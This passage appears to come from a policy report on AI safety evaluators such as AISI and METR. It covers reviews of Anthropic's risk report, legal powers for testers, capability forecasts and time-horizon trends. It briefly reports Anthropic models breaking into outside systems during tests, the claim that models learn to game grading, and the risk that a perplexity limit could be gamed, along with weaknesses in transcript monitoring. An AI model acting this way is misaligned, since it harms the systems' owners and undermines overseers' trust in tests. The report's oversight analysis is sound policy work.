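On 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as the models improve.

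The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". But that version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for a second project, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But after reading a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data, METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

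Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's wider conclusions about Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a sensible reason to redact evidence about speeding up AI research, but it means the public has to trust METR's summary. METR was at least able to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

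| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | misalignment | AI's effect on the pace of research |
| Evidence | internal risk report only | private report and extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's rights | veto publication or redact | redact non-public information |
| Redactions | none | most of the most informative evidence |

A government evaluator could read secret evidence and brief ministers on it, as intelligence agencies do. This would help ministers make decisions, but it would not help anyone check those decisions afterwards.

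The volume of internal evidence is another difficulty. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for outside review, it found a fourth that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed those. The review found no other case as serious.

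At a minute each, a person would need about 85 working years to read 9.2 million transcripts. A reviewer therefore has to use AI as well, but using the developer's model would mean having it assess related models. If the developer let it search the records, AISI could use another company's model or check a random sample by hand.

METR published its second review 16 weeks after the July date of the models it covered, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. A review of that depth would not fit into the 30 days the American executive order allows before a release, so it would have to begin during development, which is the practical reason for keeping experts inside the company.

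### Goodwill or law

British governments have considered giving AISI a legal basis before. An earlier draft bill would have made the companies' voluntary promises binding and moved AISI to arm's length from ministers, according to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. In April 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan still said that regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and described AISI's role as building evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September Narayan (2026), by then minister for AI, told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

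Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own answer, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee praises AISI's research but identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model, halt its use or make a developer report an incident. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, and that nothing obliges a company to act when AISI considers a model more dangerous than its developer does.

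The case for leaving AISI as it is rests on its record. Developers have given it unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and it tells them about the faults it finds. It had access to a Mythos model months before the EU's cybersecurity agency did. Companies may also be more open with AISI than they would be with a regulator that could fine them, and researchers may prefer working at a laboratory to working at an enforcement agency.

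That record covers only willing companies, and it is strongest for capability tests, which they have come to accept. To judge misalignment, evaluators need training records and internal logs, which are harder for developers to hand over and more likely to embarrass them. Under a voluntary system, developers decide how much of this material evaluators see, and METR's experience suggests that developers will also want to decide what evaluators can publish.

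Parliament could get much of the benefit of legal powers without turning AISI into a regulator. A separate body could hold the right to demand access and incident reports, and call in AISI to do the technical work when a company refused. AISI would otherwise keep working with developers voluntarily. Britain already separates these roles in aviation, where accident investigators can require evidence but do not assign blame. The committee likewise wants scientists to advise the government, which would decide which risks are acceptable and answer to Parliament.

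This arrangement would still strain AISI's relations with the companies somewhat, because they would know that a refusal could bring in the regulator. The damage would probably be modest if the law specified in advance what the regulator could request and protected trade secrets. A power to stop a model's release is more likely to make companies defensive, so Parliament would do best to keep the testers out of that decision.

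Britain's limited jurisdiction over foreign developers is a harder problem than their willingness to cooperate. The committee notes that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a developer might delay its British launch, and the condition would not cover a model used only in-house. An American order like the one in June could also prevent a willing company from complying. For these cases the committee favours an international convention, and it has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one during its G20 year.

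The companies' position may be shifting. When Byrne asked whether they would accept the four principles, Burnham replied that he had been talking to their leaders and that some thought intervention was needed. Support for global guardrails makes it harder for those companies to argue that a narrow legal right of access would destroy their trust in AISI, though it does not mean they have agreed to a British inspector.

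## How forecasts of transformative AI affect evaluators' deadlines (2023 to December 2026)

An evaluator that starts to expand today will finish in one to three years, so it has to plan for models nobody has built yet, and forecasts are the obvious guide. Some cover transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Most cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of mental work people do. The predicted arrival dates come from expert surveys, extrapolations of measured trends, and the heads of AI laboratories.

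### Surveys of experts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated the probability of this by given years, and others estimated the year it would reach given probabilities. Their combined answers put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. In the team's survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

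Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The same researchers gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2116, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Their expertise is also in building AI, which is a different skill from predicting it. In 2022, specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people with strong records in general forecasting gave it 2.3%. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

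For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Of the 21 who gave a clear answer, 12 expected current methods to keep improving until AI could match human AI researchers. But 16 of the 25 at some point doubted that the improvements would compound. Twenty-five people are too few for a reliable average, but their explanations for the disagreement are useful. They said that people who expect rapid progress tend to join the companies, that company staff see progress at first hand, and that companies want to impress investors. Who joins the companies and the wish to impress investors would make company forecasts too early, while seeing progress at first hand should make them better informed.

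### Extending a measured trend

AISI's time horizons for hacking follow a method that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's own tasks cover software, machine learning and hacking, and its main figure is the 50% horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. It comes from a curve fitted to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

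Here t is the time a task takes a human, and a and b are the values that best fit the results. The probability of success is 50% when a = b log t, so the horizon is e^(a/b). In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

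Forecasters plot these horizons against models' release dates and extend the trend line to, say, tasks that take a person a month. The trend line is based on METR's data, but treating month-long tasks as a sign of AGI is the forecaster's own judgement.

The estimated rate of progress depends on the year from which it is measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. AISI's estimated doubling time for hacking tasks also fell, from eight months to 4.7, though AISI had described the eight-month figure as an upper bound.

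METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

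The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and by May 2026 it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

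The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's figures, models took almost two years to get from 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) to an hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), then nine months to pass five hours (Claude Opus 4.5). If Fithian is right, the doubling times understate how much progress has sped up.

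Forecasters who rely on this trend have erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled plausible arguments that models would reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but GPT-5 had managed just over two hours by then. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* later gave a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, had already reached about 12 hours.

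Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, and models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. METR also compares models with a newcomer to a project, who would take longer than someone who knew it well.

### What laboratory leaders expect

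Company leaders usually give dates in interviews, without a published method. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress cite two dates for automating AI research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set a target of March 2028 for a "true automated researcher". In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously.

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder, uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", which means a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that he called the 65% estimate provisional.

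Paul Christiano, who once led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) explains his reasoning: training rewards models for high scores, and models are learning to game the grading. He is forecasting harm, which could occur even if no one agreed that AGI had arrived.

Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models, which outsiders can't, but predicting that transformative AI will arrive soon also helps them attract money and staff. Their forecasting record is mixed. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. The industry did not reach that level in that time, although AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

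| Forecast or measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: 50% chance that machines do every task better | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| METR: doubling time, software tasks | 7 months (March 2025) | 3 to 4 months (January 2026) |
| AISI: doubling time, hacking tasks | 8 months (November 2025) | 4.7 months (February 2026) |
| Hassabis: AGI | within a decade (May 2023) | 2 to 3 years (October 2026) |
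| Legg: AGI, later "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 (October 2023) | 65% before 2028 (November 2026) |

The expected dates have moved closer, except for Legg's, which has barely changed. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the forecasts draw on METR's trend and would share any error in it. Field's interviewees kept citing the trend, and Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the trend a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

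### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Most of these dates would come sooner if AI had begun to accelerate its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the difference. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but it cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

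If the pace of progress doubled and then held steady, four years of progress would take two. Recursive self-improvement is a stronger claim because it means that each gain speeds up the next, and one estimate of the current pace can't establish that.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. Yet on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment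 for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark included no measurement to compare with the October finding. Both could be true if AI helps a lot but only offsets the growing difficulty of the research.

Public data also do not show clearly whether AI progress has accelerated. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's own results suggest a faster trend since the Mythos models, while an independent index from Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent acceleration as of August. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. If so, a government that tests models shortly before release will notice the acceleration late.

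Tests of real work also give reasons for doubt. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

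METR's November update found a similar weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. One drawback for government testers is that they can't yet count on AI to design the harder tests they need.

So far the case for a large speed-up rests mainly on one company, and the uncertainty is wide. Planners should take the case seriously but not treat it as settled.

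### The deadline arithmetic

If the length of task that models can do doubles every D months, and a new capacity takes L months to build, then models will do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as today's by the time the capacity is ready.

| Doubling time (D) | Ready in 5 months | 18 months | 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 times | 4.8 times | 9.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 8 | 20 |
| 4.5 months | 2.2 | 16 | 55 |
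| 2.9 months (METR, since 2024) | 3.3 | 74 | 500 |

A wrong guess about the doubling time does little damage to a five-month project, such as a cyber range. In a 26-month project, the guess determines whether evaluators prepare for tasks ten times as long or 500 times as long. This favours building capacity in short stages and revising the plan after each one.

A test also has to stay useful after it opens. If it takes five months to build and is meant to be used for a year, it must still be hard for models 17 months after work begins. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow 12-fold in that time. If today's best model could just manage an attack that takes an expert 20 hours, the new test would need an attack that takes an expert about 245 hours, or six working weeks. Few experts will spend that long on a task so that evaluators can time them.

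An 18-month programme that began in December 2026 would finish in June 2028. The next table compares that date with the forecasts. It includes METR's simple model of research automation, which Fist and Khan cite.

| Forecast | Date | A programme ready in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg: 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" | before 2028 | almost 6 months late |
| Altman: automated researcher | March 2028 | 3 months late |
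| Hassabis: AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | 4 to 16 months early |
| Christiano: high risk of takeover | by November 2029 | past the halfway point of the period |
| METR: over 99% of AI research tasks automated | by 2032 | at least 3½ years early |

The programme would still be useful if it missed Legg's date, because governments would need to judge new models after "Minimal AGI" too, and Legg's forecast leaves a 35% chance that it arrives after that date. But evaluators would have to work through the first months after its arrival with the staff and tests they already had.

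Task length does not measure risk, so a model that can do tasks 16 times as long is not 16 times as dangerous. A person might spend a month translating a harmless manual but only an afternoon finding a flaw in a bank's software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a trend in software tasks can't predict when models will become dangerous in biology. The horizon also leaves out safeguards, defences and the model's tendencies. Danger can rise sharply when a model becomes able to complete the last step of an attack, even if its average score has risen only slightly.

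A more fundamental objection, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which every step is an equal improvement. Without one, even a claim that AI is improving "twice as fast" depends partly on the measure chosen. The arithmetic is still useful for showing how quickly a fixed set of tests will become too easy.

### Whether forecasts changed plans

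Clear evidence that forecasts influence evaluators' deadlines would be a plan that starts from the expected date of some capability and works backwards to when staff and buildings must be ready. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) suggested planning this way in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They called the arrival of AI systems that are strong researchers a "natural deadline" for safety measures, and thought most of these measures needed more than two years of preparation.

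Officials have used forecasts more loosely. Britain's founding paper for AISI in 2023 set it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, but gave no date by which it must be ready. AISI's Trends Report said AGI could plausibly arrive in the coming years, but warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. AISI measures doubling times to help governments prepare, and works with agencies that advise businesses, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The cyber agencies of five governments have warned that assumptions about risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

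In the United States, advocates use forecasts to argue for funding. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office could have predicted AI's energy shortage years ahead from published trends. It asks Congress to give CAISI $50-100 million a year and have it send security officials a quarterly report on AI competition. Field wants CAISI to run its own time-horizon benchmark and publish regular forecasts.

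The deadlines governments have set follow legal and diplomatic schedules rather than forecasts of transformative AI. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days from the president's signature, and the deadlines in H.R. 9363 would run from enactment. The EU's enforcement date came from the AI Act's timetable, and AISI's deadline for new standards comes from a G20 meeting.

Model releases and accidents have left clearer traces.

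| Event | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Executive Order 14409, 56 days later | strong: the order targets the kind of ability that caused the alarm |
| AISI's agents attack real organisations, July 2026 | a pause in the riskiest tests, then tighter controls | direct: AISI gave this reason |
| Summer incidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic | £120 million for AISI in October | order of events only |
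| AISI solves nothing new but reports two models beating its hardest range, 1 December | a warning from Britain's cyber agency the same day | strong on timing, and the subject is the same |
| AISI directors' letter, 29 November | new cabinet committee, announced the next day | weak: officials probably prepared it earlier |

NCSC published its warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the day AISI reported the Zero Energy results. Those results were measurements of existing models, so in this case testing rather than forecasting shaped official advice.

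The administration's $27 million request for CAISI does not fit the pattern of reacting to shocks, because it predates Mythos Preview. Officials may have had forecasts in mind, but the many new tasks they gave CAISI in 2025 are enough to explain a bigger budget. Forecasts may also have an indirect effect, by preparing officials to recognise an important model when it arrives, but the order of events can't show whether that happened in April.

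### Preparing for an uncertain date

Evaluators that prepare too early waste money on tests that become obsolete before anyone needs them, and on secure buildings that developers may refuse to use. If they wait too long, officials have to improvise. Fist and Khan fear that a sudden scare would lead to badly designed or draconian laws, and cite a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

The Institute for Progress's equipped centre would cost about $74 million a year more than CAISI does now. Assuming an attack would do $50 billion of damage, the extra spending would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of the attack by 0.15 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured how much evaluators reduce the chance. This rough calculation supports early spending on things that keep their value, such as trained staff and security clearances, more than it supports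 stockpiling tests.

Standing contracts suit this uncertainty because a government can agree prices and security terms with several testing firms in advance, pay a modest retainer, and order a new range when testing requires one. This would save negotiating time, but building the range would still take months.

Reserve staff are another option. The America First Policy Institute proposes a "Tech Force Reserve" of specialists who keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. At 250 working days a year, 100 reservists could do the work of at most 52 full-time staff. Reservists could get their security clearances before an emergency. But many would work for AI companies, so officials would have to keep them away from their employers' models and those of close competitors.

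Congress or Parliament could also approve money in advance and release it when models pass a measured threshold, set low enough to leave time to prepare before models become dangerous. If officials worried about models that could do a month's work (160 hours), needed 18 months to prepare and expected the length of work models can do to double every 4.5 months, they would have to release the money when models reached 10 hours, a sixteenth of that length. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed 10 hours on METR's scale by early 2026.

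Such a trigger can easily go off too early or too late. If the doubling time then fell to 2.9 months, models would reach 160 hours in under a year and the new capacity would arrive more than six months late. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would move the trigger by over five months in either direction. A safer rule would use several tests and release the money by a fixed date regardless of their results.

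Officials would also have to agree on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds no consensus on this.

### Limits tied to measured capability

In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Under the proposal, laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time.

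Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if the probability is one in four, its perplexity is 4. In general, perplexity is e^(−m), where m is the average natural logarithm of those probabilities. The test is cheap to run, gives a single number and does not need experts to write tasks that models soon solve.

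On 4 December Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but raised several objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay under the limit while its model became more dangerous.

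Under such an agreement, evaluators would need secret text that no model had seen in training, and a common unit of measurement, because developers divide text into tokens differently. They would also need versions of the models from before the final stages of training, because those stages can change how well a model predicts ordinary text. They would have to test hacking, biology and research skills separately, and decide whether the safeguards were adequate, which perplexity does not measure.

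METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure one model's time horizon. If five developers each submitted a new version every month, these measurements alone would keep up to three teams busy all year.

Fist and Khan would instead set thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research, and move computing power and staff from the riskiest kinds into safety work and useful applications. These thresholds would track the danger more closely but are harder to measure from outside a laboratory. Clymer and colleagues suggest a threshold at which a laboratory would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half its software engineers and researchers. No laboratory will test this directly, so evaluators would have to estimate whether the threshold has been reached from internal records and staff interviews.
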